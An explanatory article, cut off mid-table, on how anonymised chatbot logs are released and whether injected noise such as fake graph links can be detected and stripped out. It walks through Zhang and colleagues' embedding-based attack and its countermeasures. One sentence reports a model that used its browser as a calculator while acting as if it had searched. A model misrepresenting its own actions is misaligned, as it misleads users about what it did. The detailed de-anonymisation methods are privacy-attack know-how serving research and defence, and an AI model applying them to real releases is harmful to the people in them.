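# Can the noise in anonymised chatbot logs be detected and removed?

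## How chatbot logs are shared and anonymised

A chatbot log is the stored text of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, with some data about when and how it took place. Companies and university groups share these logs with researchers who study how chatbots fail and how people misuse them. Companies are also sometimes forced to share them, as when a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Before releasing logs, the publisher usually anonymises them, which means altering them so that readers cannot tell who wrote what.

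Perturbation is a family of methods that add, delete or replace parts of the data, either at random or by rule. A publisher might replace words with similar ones, give people false names, or mix invented conversations with real ones. The protection depends at least partly on readers not knowing which parts are false, so it is weaker when those parts are easier to detect and remove.

### What a record contains

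The simplest records hold little besides text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of the same name, which contains one million conversations. Each record has five fields: a conversation number, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of an automatic content filter. The text alternates between user turns (what the person typed) and assistant turns (what the model answered).

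WildChat, a larger public set, adds the time, the user's country and state, and some request headers, which are lines in which a web browser reports its language and software. It also carries a hash of the user's IP address. A hash is a code that a fixed rule computes from the address: the same address always gives the same code, and nobody can run the rule backwards. So the address disappears, but a reader can still see that two conversations came from the same place. (Hashing alone is weak cover for an IP address. Only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older kind exist, and an attacker who knows the rule can hash them all and compare, unless the publisher mixed in a secret key.)

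### Why researchers want real logs

The clearest case for using real logs comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took people's conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user turn, had the new model write the next answer, and counted the bad answers. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, from which software had already removed account identifiers and identifying details.

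For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of hard prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were right 54% of the time on the same categories. Real conversations also look less like tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real traffic. Some forecasts were badly off. For one fault, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the predicted rate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to the replay software rather than to the logs.

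Invented conversations do worse for a different reason, which is that language models don't write like real users. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had language models play the user in the same tasks, and compared the results. Real users typed 150 words per conversation on average, while models told to act as users typed between 309 and 2,102. The models also gave more praise, expressed more joy and volunteered more background, and most of them made fewer grammatical errors, so a chatbot tested on such users will look better than it is.

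Even real chatbot logs can misrepresent the traffic a researcher wants to study. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat in place of recent OpenAI traffic, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Anthropic (2026) found the same problem when it let outside teams study its usage data in aggregate. Questions that had worked on WildChat, which leans towards casual and creative use, sometimes produced misleading answers on conversations with Anthropic's own model, Claude.

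Much of this research measures frequencies, which injected records (invented entries that a publisher adds to hide the real ones) distort. If a share *f* of a release is invented, and a fault occurs at rate *r* in the real conversations and *r′* in the invented ones, a researcher who cannot tell them apart measures a rate of (1 − *f*)*r* + *f r′*. The calculator fault occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4; if a fifth of a release were invented and free of the fault, the measured rate would be 28 per 100,000. Correcting for this requires knowing *f* and *r′*, so honest researchers have nearly as much reason as attackers to want the invented records removed.

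### Five public releases

WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish their chats. Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered sessions with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. The sessions came from public code repositories on GitHub whose developers had switched on a logging tool. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used web archives to find conversations that people had made public through the "share" links of five chatbot services. Anthropic (2025) instead published interviews of 10 to 15 minutes in which Claude asked professionals about their use of AI.

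What each publisher took out is mostly on record. What remains linkable is clearest from Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, who had to group conversations by author to build a re-identification benchmark. (Re-identification means linking a released record to the person it came from.)

| Release | Size | What the publisher removed or masked | What still links conversations |
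|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (4.8M version, non-toxic part) | 3.2 million conversations from about 1.8 million hashed addresses | Toxic conversations; detected personal details | Hashed IP address, browser headers, country and state |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations from 210,479 users | Conversations with detected personal details | No user code among the listed fields |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user prompts | Detected personal details; passwords and keys | GitHub username or repository name |
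| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations with 660,293 turns | Detected personal details; conversations mostly in unsupported languages | Little: user identifiers are hashed, and Pham and colleagues treat the set as having no user identities |
| Anthropic Interviewer | 1,250 transcripts, 125 of them from scientists | Some identifying details | Only what each person described about their work |

The usual tool is named-entity recognition, software that labels the names, places and organisations in a text so that a second step can mask them. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, call this standard practice for large text releases and cite WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and SWE-chat among their examples. Baumann and colleagues followed WildChat in using Presidio, Microsoft's open-source program for this task, and also ran a separate scanner for leaked credentials. Zheng and colleagues instead report making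 a best effort to remove whole conversations that contained personal details. They deliberately kept unsafe conversations, about 5% of the total, and used 50 of them to build a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Yan and colleagues went further than most by replacing everything Presidio found with the same REDACTED placeholder, so a reader cannot tell a covered name from a covered telephone number. They also dropped conversations unless more than half of the messages were in one of the 11 languages that Presidio's models handle, and kept 92% of the messages they had processed. To check the redaction, they ran a second model on the redacted text, and it flagged 51,041 of about 1.06 million ChatGPT messages as possibly still identifying. People then reviewed a sample of 50 flagged entries from across the platforms and found that only 3.7% of the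 flags were right. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the redaction works very well, but a review of flagged messages cannot reveal identifying details that both programs missed.

Smaller releases can be anonymised more carefully. *SENSE-7* (2025), a set of conversations collected for research on empathy, used a language model to mask job titles, employers, relatives and colleagues as well as names. It then discarded 23 of 695 conversations because masking them enough to make them safe would have spoiled them.

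Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of the redacted interviews Anthropic had released to specific published works and wrote to the company. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

The five publishers masked, deleted, filtered and hashed data, but none describes adding random noise or injecting records. So the main public chat logs have no hidden noise to remove, and the question is what would happen if publishers borrowed the technique from other kinds of data. Wen and Li have tested plausible false details as a defence, on interviews they had generated themselves.

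Real logs contain a lot of machine-made text that nobody added to protect privacy. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk. Pham and colleagues removed WildChat conversations from different users that shared their first or last 50 characters, since most came from bots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, discards 677,000 WildChat conversations from 3,099 hashed addresses that look like shared networks, and still finds huge unexplained spikes in the later data. An odd-looking conversation may therefore have been in the original log, so its oddness doesn't show that it was injected.

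### Five ways to alter one conversation

A user might write, "My sister Maria Keller starts chemotherapy in Leeds on 4 March. Help me write to her manager at Norvik Foods." A publisher could treat this message in any of the following ways.

| Method | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Masking: visible placeholders replace identifiers | "My sister [NAME] starts chemotherapy in [CITY] on [DATE]. Help me write to her manager at [COMPANY]." |
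| Surrogates: realistic invented values replace identifiers | "My sister Joan Pryce starts chemotherapy in Hull on 19 May. Help me write to her manager at Aldane Foods." |
| Word noise: a random procedure swaps words for related words | "My cousin Maria Turner begins radiotherapy in York on 4 April. Help me speak to her boss at Norvik Drinks." |
| Injected records: invented conversations join the real ones | The original message, along with others such as "My uncle Tom Reyes has a hip operation in Cardiff. Help me write to his landlord." |
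| Full synthetic replacement: a model writes a new dataset and the publisher withholds the real one | "A relative of mine needs time off for treatment. Draft a letter to her employer." |

Detecting the alteration helps an attacker much more in some rows than in others. A mask is visible from the start, so the attacker only has to guess what it covers. An attacker who correctly judges "Joan Pryce" to be a surrogate knows no more than a mask would have shown, and still has to guess the real name, Maria Keller. Word noise is similar, except that the replacement word is usually close in meaning to the original and so gives a hint about it. Injected records are the exception, because deleting them once they are identified restores the original data in full. With full synthetic replacement, the release contains no real records to find, unless the model copied passages from its training data.

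Publishers can combine these methods. For instance, surrogates can hide the mistakes of masking software, because if the software misses a real name, a reader has no obvious way to tell it from the false ones around it.

### Measuring protection and detection

The oldest of the standard measures is k-anonymity. It is based on quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as postcode or birth date that do not name a person but that outsiders can look up. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its full combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. If a release gives only country and month, and every combination covers at least five users, it is 5-anonymous. Wen and Li cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Free text is even harder to make k-anonymous, because almost any detail in a conversation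 can serve as a quasi-identifier, and few conversations of any real length share all their details with four others, as 5-anonymity would require.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the release, where k-anonymity is a property of the released table. Call the procedure *M*. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

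$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 10, it can make an output up to about 22,000 times more likely, so there is almost no privacy guarantee. In a classic example, each person in a survey secretly tosses a coin, tells the truth on heads, and answers yes or no at random on tails. A person says yes with probability 3/4 if that is their true answer and 1/4 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the coin rule and the value of ε.

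Many methods for text protect one word at a time, so the two datasets *D* and *D′* differ in a single word, and the budgets of separately treated words add up. In the WildChat sample of Pham and colleagues, the median conversation has 45 words from the user, so a strict-sounding budget of 1 per word can add up to 45 for a conversation of that length.

Other measures describe how well a detector finds the false items in a release. Most detectors give each item a plausibility score, which measures how well it fits the pattern of the rest, and treat items with low scores as suspicious. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random false item as more suspicious than a random real one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two false items get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three real items get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false item ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

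Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags. If a release of 10,000 conversations contains 100 fakes, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the real conversations (495), its recall is 90%. Its precision is 90 out of 585, or 15%, so an attacker who deleted everything flagged would lose more than five real conversations for each fake removed. On a release that is half fake, the same detector would have a precision of 95%, with the same recall and AUC. A high AUC alone is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could clean a particular release.

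### Three separate harms

Reconstruction means undoing the noise to recover all or part of the original data from the perturbed release. In the example, the attacker works out that "Hull" replaced "Leeds". This does not yet identify anyone, because many people in Leeds have a sister in treatment.

Re-identification means naming the person, and it does not require reconstruction. A colleague at the food company might recognise the situation from the masked version alone. The hashed addresses in WildChat and the usernames in SWE-chat make re-identification easier because they link one person's conversations, and clues that are harmless individually can together reveal who someone is.

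The remaining harm is attribute inference, which means learning something sensitive about a person from the data. It can happen even when an attacker cannot tell which record belongs to whom. For example, if an attacker knows that a woman's conversation is one of five in a 5-anonymous group, and all five are about cancer, the attacker learns that hers is about cancer without knowing which one it is.

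Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also distinguishes naming a person from inferring something about them. Its threat model for the data that Anthropic shares with outside researchers lists "identity linkage", such as showing that a particular named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, and "attribute disclosure", such as inferring that a particular person has a serious illness. Anthropic tests each release against draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. Under these guidelines, anonymous data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, must not be matchable with information about the same person held elsewhere, and must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. Reconstruction is not one of the tests, so by this standard removing the noise does damage only when it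 helps someone name a person or learn something about them. A release may still fail all three tests even if nobody can remove its noise.

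## How fake links were found in anonymised social graphs

A social graph represents each person as a node and each friendship or exchange of messages as a link between two nodes. Social networks share these graphs with advertisers and academic researchers. Replacing names with random numbers gives people little protection, because the pattern of links around a person can be distinctive enough to identify them. So publishers can also alter the links, usually by adding fake ones. These fake links are the simplest kind of injected record.

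*Towards Plausible Graph Anonymization* (Zhang, Humbert and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can find many of the fake links using only the released graph. The fake links stood out because they often joined people who had almost no friends in common, whereas real friends usually share some. The paper has two main versions, which report different numbers. The 2017 preprint gives AUC, precision and recall for a graph of emails at the energy company Enron and for two Facebook graphs (Facebook1 and Facebook2). The 2020 conference version labels its graphs Enron, NO and SNAP, and reports F1, which combines precision and recall.

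### Two schemes that add links

Liu and Terzi (2008), in *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs*, designed the scheme that Zhang and colleagues call k-DA. It guards against an attacker who knows how many friends the target has (the target's degree) and looks for a node with that many links. A graph is *k*-degree anonymous if every node shares its degree with at least *k* − 1 others, so this attacker is left with at least *k* candidates.

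The publisher sorts people by degree (the number of links each has), splits them into groups of at least *k*, and sets everyone's target to the highest degree in their group. An algorithm finds the split that needs the fewest extra links. The publisher then adds links until everyone reaches their target. The strict form of the scheme keeps every real link, while a relaxed form gives up some to make the targets easier to meet.

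A graph of eight people illustrates the problem. A, B, C and D form one circle, in which everyone is friends except A and D. E, F, G and H form another, in which everyone is friends except E and H. The two circles are connected by a friendship between D and E. A and H have two friends each, and the other six people have three. If the publisher wants *k* = 3, too few people have a degree of two, and the smallest fix is one fake link between A and H. Everyone then has three friends, so degree no longer distinguishes anyone. But before the link was added, A and H were the two people farthest apart in the graph, with four others on the shortest path between them.

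k-DA doesn't check whether two people would plausibly be friends. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested picks partners by how many links they still need. Liu and Terzi wanted to hide people's identities, and argued that relationships need no separate protection once nobody can tell which node is whom. By that standard, finding the fake links does harm mainly if it reveals people's true degrees.

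The other scheme, SalaDP, comes from *Sharing Graphs using Differentially Private Graph Models* (2011), by Alessandra Sala, Zhao and colleagues. The publisher first counts how many links join people with each combination of degrees, where a person's degree is their number of friends. In the original eight-person graph, four links join someone with two friends to someone with three, and seven links join two people with three friends each. The publisher adds random noise to these counts and generates a graph that fits the noisy counts. SalaDP aims for differential privacy for links, so the two datasets in the definition differ in one link instead of one person's data.

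The noise has to be large because one link affects many counts. If A and H became friends, both would have three friends. The four links of the first type would become links of the second type, and the new link would join them, so the counts would change from 4 and 7 to 0 and 12, a total change of nine. In general, a new link between people with *d* and *d′* friends changes the counts by up to 2(*d* + *d′*) + 1. If nobody has more than *d*<sub>max</sub> friends, the change is at most 4*d*<sub>max</sub> + 1, and the average size of the noise on each count is

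$$\frac{4d_{\max}+1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a maximum of 100 friends and a privacy budget of ε = 10, the noise is about 40 links per count. Sala and colleagues reduced it roughly tenfold by grouping the counts by number of friends, so that counts for people with few friends need little noise. Smoothing the noisy counts then halved the remaining error. They still generated graphs only for budgets between 5 and 100. Below ε = 1, the noise on larger graphs was so great that their software could not build a graph to match the counts.

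### How the attacker scores a link

The attacker has the released graph and knows which scheme the publisher used, but has neither the original graph nor any examples of links marked as real or fake. The attacker first describes each person by their surroundings in the graph.

The attacker uses random walks through the graph. Each walk starts at one person and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current person. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 walks of length 100 per person. They treated each walk as a sentence and each person as a word, and gave the sentences to word2vec, a program written for text. Word2vec learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word from the words that appear near it, so two people whose walks pass through many of the same people get similar vectors. These vectors, called node embeddings, had 128 numbers each for k-DA and 512 for SalaDP.

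The plausibility score of a link between *u* and *v* is the cosine similarity of their vectors *f*(*u*) and *f*(*v*):

$$s(u,v)=\frac{f(u)\cdot f(v)}{\lVert f(u)\rVert\,\lVert f(v)\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is wider. A low score means the two linked people belong to different social circles.

Word2vec is too laborious to run by hand, but the eight-person graph allows a simpler calculation on the same principle. Everyone in the released graph has three friends, so there are nine equally likely walks of two steps from any starting point. Counting every stop on those nine walks gives each person a vector of eight numbers:

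| Walks starting from | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For the real link between A and B, multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 55. The rows have lengths, as vectors, of √56 and √68, so the score is 55/61.7, or 0.89. For the fake link between A and H, the products add up to 34 and both lengths are √56, so the score is 34/56, or 0.61. All ten links inside the two circles score 0.89 or more, so the fake link stands out at 0.61.

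The real friendship between D and E also scores 0.61, because it connects the same two circles as the fake link and has the same position in the released graph. An attacker who deletes both low-scoring links removes the only fake but loses a real friendship, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The AUC is still 0.95, counting the tie as half, because the fake link scores lower than ten of the eleven real ones. The score measures whether a link crosses between circles, which is only indirect evidence that the link is fake.

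The fake link is also somewhat harder to detect because it raises the score of the pair it connects. Before the publisher added it, two-step walks from A and from H had no stops in common, so A and H would have scored 0. With the link, walks from each can reach the other's friends. This effect is strong when everyone has three friends and much weaker when people have dozens.

Zhang and colleagues chose the length of the vectors for each scheme by checking which length gave the best results against the known answers. A real attacker cannot do this on the released graph, but could instead tune the attack on a shadow dataset, which is another social graph that the attacker holds and perturbs with the same scheme. The best lengths were the same for all three graphs in the preprint, so a length tuned on one network might well work on another.

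### How the attacker decides which links to delete

After scoring every link, the attacker still needs a cutoff to separate the real links from the fake ones. On Facebook1 after k-DA, the real links' scores followed a bell curve centred around 0.6, and the fake links' scores followed one centred around 0.05. The attacker sees only the combined scores and tries to work out the two curves from them.

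The tool for this is a Gaussian mixture model, in which the density of scores is

$$p(s)=w_0\,N(s\mid\mu_0,\sigma_0)+w_1\,N(s\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1).$$

Here *N* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The labels 0 and 1 stand for real and fake links, and the weights *w* are their shares of the release. Given all six values, Bayes' rule turns the score of a link into the probability that it is fake:

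$$P(\text{fake}\mid s)=\frac{w_1\,N(s\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{w_0\,N(s\mid\mu_0,\sigma_0)+w_1\,N(s\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1)}.$$

The attacker finds the six values by expectation maximisation. Starting from random values, the method uses the formula above to give each link a probability of being fake, then recalculates the six values from those probabilities. For instance, the new mean of the fake curve is the average score of all links, weighted by each link's probability of being fake, and the new weight *w*<sub>1</sub> is the average of those probabilities. The method repeats these two steps until the fit hardly improves.

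Finally, the attacker deletes every link that is more likely fake than real. Suppose that 4% of links are fake, and that scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for real links, and a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for fake ones (the standard deviations are made up for illustration). A link with a score of 0.1 then has an 89% chance of being fake, so the attacker deletes it. A link with a score of 0.2 has a 45% chance of being fake, so the attacker keeps it. That score is much more typical of fake links than of real ones, but real links are so much more common that the link is still slightly more likely to be real.

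In a 2019 poster, Zhang and colleagues describe this as setting the cutoff where the two curves cross. They note that an attacker can move the cutoff to catch more fake links or keep more real ones.

### How many fake links the attack found

Zhang and colleagues ran k-DA with *k* at 50, 75 and 100, and SalaDP with ε at 10, 50 and 100. They ran both schemes with an open-source toolkit described in *SecGraph* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2015). The table gives preprint results for the weakest setting of k-DA and the strictest of SalaDP. The fifth column gives the precision of an attacker who picks the same number of links at random.

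| Graph and scheme | Fake links added, as a share of original links | AUC | Precision | Precision at random | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, k-DA (*k* = 50) | 22.1% | 0.960 | 0.705 | 0.196 | 0.867 |
| Facebook1, k-DA (*k* = 50) | 4.1% | 0.967 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.768 |
| Facebook2, k-DA (*k* = 50) | 33.7% | 0.975 | 0.775 | 0.285 | 0.980 |
| Enron, SalaDP (ε = 10) | 218.8% | 0.823 | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.933 |
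| Facebook1, SalaDP (ε = 10) | 120.9% | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.552 | 0.827 |
| Facebook2, SalaDP (ε = 10) | 22.5% | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.118 | 0.684 |

Across all settings, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98 for k-DA and between 0.82 and 0.98 for SalaDP. Stricter privacy settings did little to hide the fake links. On Enron, raising *k* from 50 to 100 lowered the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.94. It also raised the precision from 0.705 to 0.801, because a higher *k* requires more fake links.

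The embeddings were much better at telling fake links from real ones than simpler measures, such as the number of friends two linked people share. On Facebook1 at *k* = 50, when the cutoff was set to wrongly flag 10% of real links, embeddings caught 93% of the fake links and shared friends caught 56%. When it was set to flag only 1% of real links, they caught 59% and 17%.

The same numbers suggest that the bell curves fit the scores only roughly. If they fit perfectly, no other cutoff could make fewer total mistakes than the fitted rule. On this graph, the fitted rule caught 77% of the fake links and wrongly deleted a little under 3% of the real ones. Because real links outnumber fake ones by about 24 to 1, the stricter cutoff makes fewer mistakes in total, even though it misses more fakes.

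The share of fake links matters even more in the two Facebook1 rows. The AUC is higher for k-DA than for SalaDP, but 45% of the links the attacker deleted under k-DA were real, compared with 6% under SalaDP. SalaDP had more than doubled the number of links in the graph.

The attacker did worst on the Enron graph anonymised with SalaDP, which added about 219 fake links for every 100 original ones. The fitted rule flagged nearly nine-tenths of the links in the release as fake, including about four-fifths of the real ones, and its precision was barely better than random guessing.

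The 2019 poster reports F1 scores above 0.8 in several cases. The preprint's figures for k-DA at *k* = 50 give F1 scores of 0.78 on Enron, 0.64 on Facebook1 and 0.87 on Facebook2, so the two versions' results are at least in the same range.

### How close the attacker came to the original graph

Removing fake links does not fully reconstruct the original graph, because both schemes also delete some real links, which the attack does not try to restore. SalaDP deletes at most 4.9% of the original links, while k-DA deletes up to 26.5%, on Facebook2 at *k* = 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods for predicting missing links might recover some of the deleted links, but this is much harder because the attacker would have to consider every pair of people who are not linked.

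By the preprint's figures, for every 100 links in the original Facebook1 graph, k-DA at *k* = 50 deleted about two and added about four fake ones, so the released graph had six errors. The attacker removed about three of the fake links but also nearly three real ones, which left about 5.5 errors, hardly fewer than before. The attack worked much better on Facebook2, where it reduced the errors from about 49 to about 25 per 100 original links.

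k-DA is meant to hide people's degrees, so Zhang and colleagues measured the privacy loss by comparing degrees before and after the attack. On Facebook1 at *k* = 50, degrees in the release were off by 0.541 links on average, and the attack reduced this to 0.499. On Enron the error fell from 1.22 to 0.99, and on Facebook2 from 8.2 to 6.6. Degrees on Facebook2 improved less than the links did, probably because fake links had offset deleted ones. If a person lost one real link and gained one fake one, their degree was already right, and removing the fake link makes it wrong.

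Cleaning brought the degrees closer to the truth in every case, but they were still wrong for many people. An attacker who looks for someone with exactly 37 friends may miss them because the cleaning deleted one of their real links. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and argue that a careful attacker would allow for small differences. Even that would not help in the eight-person graph, where the average error stays at a quarter of a link. The release gave A and H one friend too many, and the cleaned graph gives D and E one too few.

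Zhang and colleagues generated 100 anonymised graphs per setting with SalaDP and measured how far the degree counts were from the true ones. At ε = 10, cleaning reduced the average error per count from 12.0 to 5.0 on Enron, from 16.0 to 8.0 on Facebook1 and from 5.7 to 3.7 on Facebook2. The noise also became more predictable, as measured by its entropy. At ε = 100, entropy fell from 2.03 to 0.18 on Enron, but only from 2.21 to 2.00 on Facebook2.

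The Enron result at ε = 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because this is the graph on which the attack lost most of the real links. The release had about 319 links for every 100 original ones, and the cleaned graph had about 36. That is much closer to 100, so an improvement in the counts is unsurprising. Deleting the same number of links at random would have given the same total, so the error in the counts can fall sharply without the attacker learning which friendships are real.

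### Whether differential privacy still applied

Zhang and colleagues point out that their attack cannot violate the differential privacy of SalaDP, because differential privacy survives post-processing. Further calculations on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data. But the guarantee covers a released graph only if the publisher built that graph from the noisy counts alone.

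In Sala and colleagues' scheme, the publisher uses the original graph only once, to count the links. The publisher then works only with noisy versions of those counts, and can generate any number of graphs from them without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The software that Zhang and colleagues tested seems to have worked differently. They describe SalaDP as a scheme that mainly adds fake links to the original graph, and in their runs the released graphs kept between 95.1% and 99.8% of the original links. A new graph drawn only from the counts would share few links with the original, because the counts record how many friends people have, not who they are friends with. So the software must have used the original links a second time, which the theorem does not cover.

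Suppose six people form either a ring, in which each is friends with the two people beside them, or two separate triangles. Both graphs have six links and give everyone two friends, so their degree counts are identical. If a publisher draws a new graph from noisy versions of these counts, both originals are equally likely to produce any given release, so an attacker cannot learn which was the true one. If the publisher instead keeps the original links and adds a few fake ones, the release still contains the whole ring or both triangles, and the attacker may be able to tell which.

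This means that the proof for the noisy counts doesn't cover the edited graphs, so the editing step would need its own proof. The edited graphs may still stay within the limit that ε sets. The original design also has a smaller gap, because its noise depends on the largest degree in the private graph, which a single link can change. A strict proof needs a maximum degree fixed without looking at the data.

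The privacy budgets in these experiments were in any case too large to offer much protection. At ε = 10, a publisher could report whether each pair of people are friends, giving the true answer with 99.995% probability and the false one otherwise, and still satisfy differential privacy for links. Facebook2 has 4,039 users and about 8.2 million possible pairs, so a network of that size would get only about 370 wrong answers. A valid guarantee at ε = 10 can therefore allow almost the whole graph to be reconstructed, and a guarantee at ε = 100 is weaker still.

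The SalaDP results are good evidence against adding fake links to a real graph, but weak evidence against generating a new graph from noisy statistics. Later research has continued with the second approach. In *Neural Graph Generation from Graph Statistics*, Zahirnia, Hu and colleagues train a neural network to generate graphs from aggregate statistics, without showing it the original links. A graph made this way is not a mix of original and fake links, so an attacker cannot clean it by deleting implausible ones. How much the graph reveals depends on the statistics used to generate it.

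### Making the fake links more plausible

Implausible fake links can be detected, so Zhang and colleagues try to add fake links whose plausibility scores follow the same range as those of the real links. Adding only the most plausible links would also look suspicious, as they note in the slides for their conference talk, because it would create an unnatural cluster of very high scores.

The publisher first computes the scores of all links in the original graph and fits a bell curve to them. The anonymisation scheme then calculates, as before, how many fake links each person needs. When there is a choice of partners, it picks at random, weighting each candidate by the height of the bell curve at that candidate's score. The degree targets or noisy counts stay the same, so under k-DA at least *k* people still share each degree.

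In the preprint, the repair lowered the AUC in every case, but by very different amounts. With k-DA at *k* = 50, it fell from 0.967 to 0.628 on Facebook1 and from 0.960 to 0.677 on Enron, but only from 0.975 to 0.939 on Facebook2. With SalaDP at ε = 10, it fell from 0.971 to 0.723 on Facebook2, but only from 0.930 to 0.853 on Facebook1. The repair impaired cleaning more than the AUC figures show. On Facebook1 with SalaDP at ε = 100, precision fell from 49% to about 27% at a similar recall, which means that nearly three of every four links the attacker deletes are real.

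The conference version reports the effect as a change in F1. According to the slides, the repair lowered F1 by 26 to 51% for k-DA and by 37 to 48% for SalaDP. These figures come from the graphs labelled Enron, NO and SNAP. They measure the final decision about each link, so they are not comparable with the drops in AUC.

Even after the repair, fake links still scored lower than real ones on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how few pairs of strangers look like friends. The sampling method makes this worse, because it weights each candidate by plausibility but doesn't correct for the number of implausible candidates. Suppose someone has 1,000 possible partners with a score of 0.1 and ten with a score of 0.6, and the bell curve for real links has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Each implausible candidate gets only about 0.4% of the weight of a plausible one, but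 together they receive 28% of the fake links. Fewer than one in a thousand real links would score as low as 0.1.

A publisher could correct for the number of candidates, but only where enough plausible strangers exist, and the scheme's targets may rule some of them out. In the eight-person graph, a plausible partner for A is D, who shares two friends with A. But D already has three friends, and a fourth would give D a degree that too few others share. The only way to meet the targets with few fake links is to link A to H, however implausible that link looks. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar shortage on Facebook2, a small network in which a high *k* requires very many fake links.

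The repair also made the graphs more useful to researchers, because plausible links distort the network less. One test compared each person's influence, measured by their connections to other well-connected people, in the original and anonymised graphs. On Facebook1 at *k* = 50, the similarity rose from 0.836 to 0.985. The number of triangles (three people who are all friends) around each person also became more accurate in most cases.

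The 2020 conference version reports that the repair reduced an attacker's success at re-identifying people by up to 30%, so most of that success remained. The test used an attack by Narayanan and Shmatikov, in which the attacker has a second graph that covers some of the same people and matches the two by their patterns of links. The preprint had left open whether cleaning a graph first would make re-identification easier.

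The preprint's detection tests also favour the publisher. They use the same kind of plausibility score that the repair was designed to satisfy, so they show how well the repair resists an attacker who has not adapted to it. An attacker who knows about the repair could look for other signs, such as links that fit the graph structure around two people but not their ages or locations. Zhang and colleagues say that other properties of links might improve detection, but do not specify which.

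The scheme that best resisted the attack, proposed by Mittal and colleagues, replaces real links with links between people whom short random walks connect. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Facebook1 with walks of four steps, it replaced 92% of the original links, and their attack reached an AUC of only about 0.7. The scheme also substantially reduced the graph's usefulness. Even a perfect detector would have been of limited use to an attacker, because deleting every fake link would leave only 8% of the friendships.

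## When noise can be separated from data

The attack on social graphs is a special case of a rule that applies to any release containing fake items, whether they are links, table rows or conversations. The rule gives the best possible guess about whether an item is fake, and it also shows when no attacker can do better than chance.

### The odds that an item is fake

Suppose a share π of the release is fake. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the publisher's noise produces a particular item *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability of the same item in real data. By Bayes' rule,

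$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the item is fake after the attacker has looked at it. The fraction π/(1 − π) is the prior odds, the odds before looking, and *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio. If one conversation in ten is fake, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A conversation that is 18 times as likely under the noise as in real data then has posterior odds of 18 to 9, or a 67% chance of being fake.

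A plausibility score usually comes from a density model of real data, so it estimates only *p*(*x*). That was enough for the graphs, because most of the fake links joined people who were unlikely to be friends. It can fail badly for text. The numbers below are made up but reflect two known patterns: language models write longer and politer messages than people do, and real logs contain a lot of junk from scripts.

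| Kind of conversation | Share of real ones | Share of fakes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
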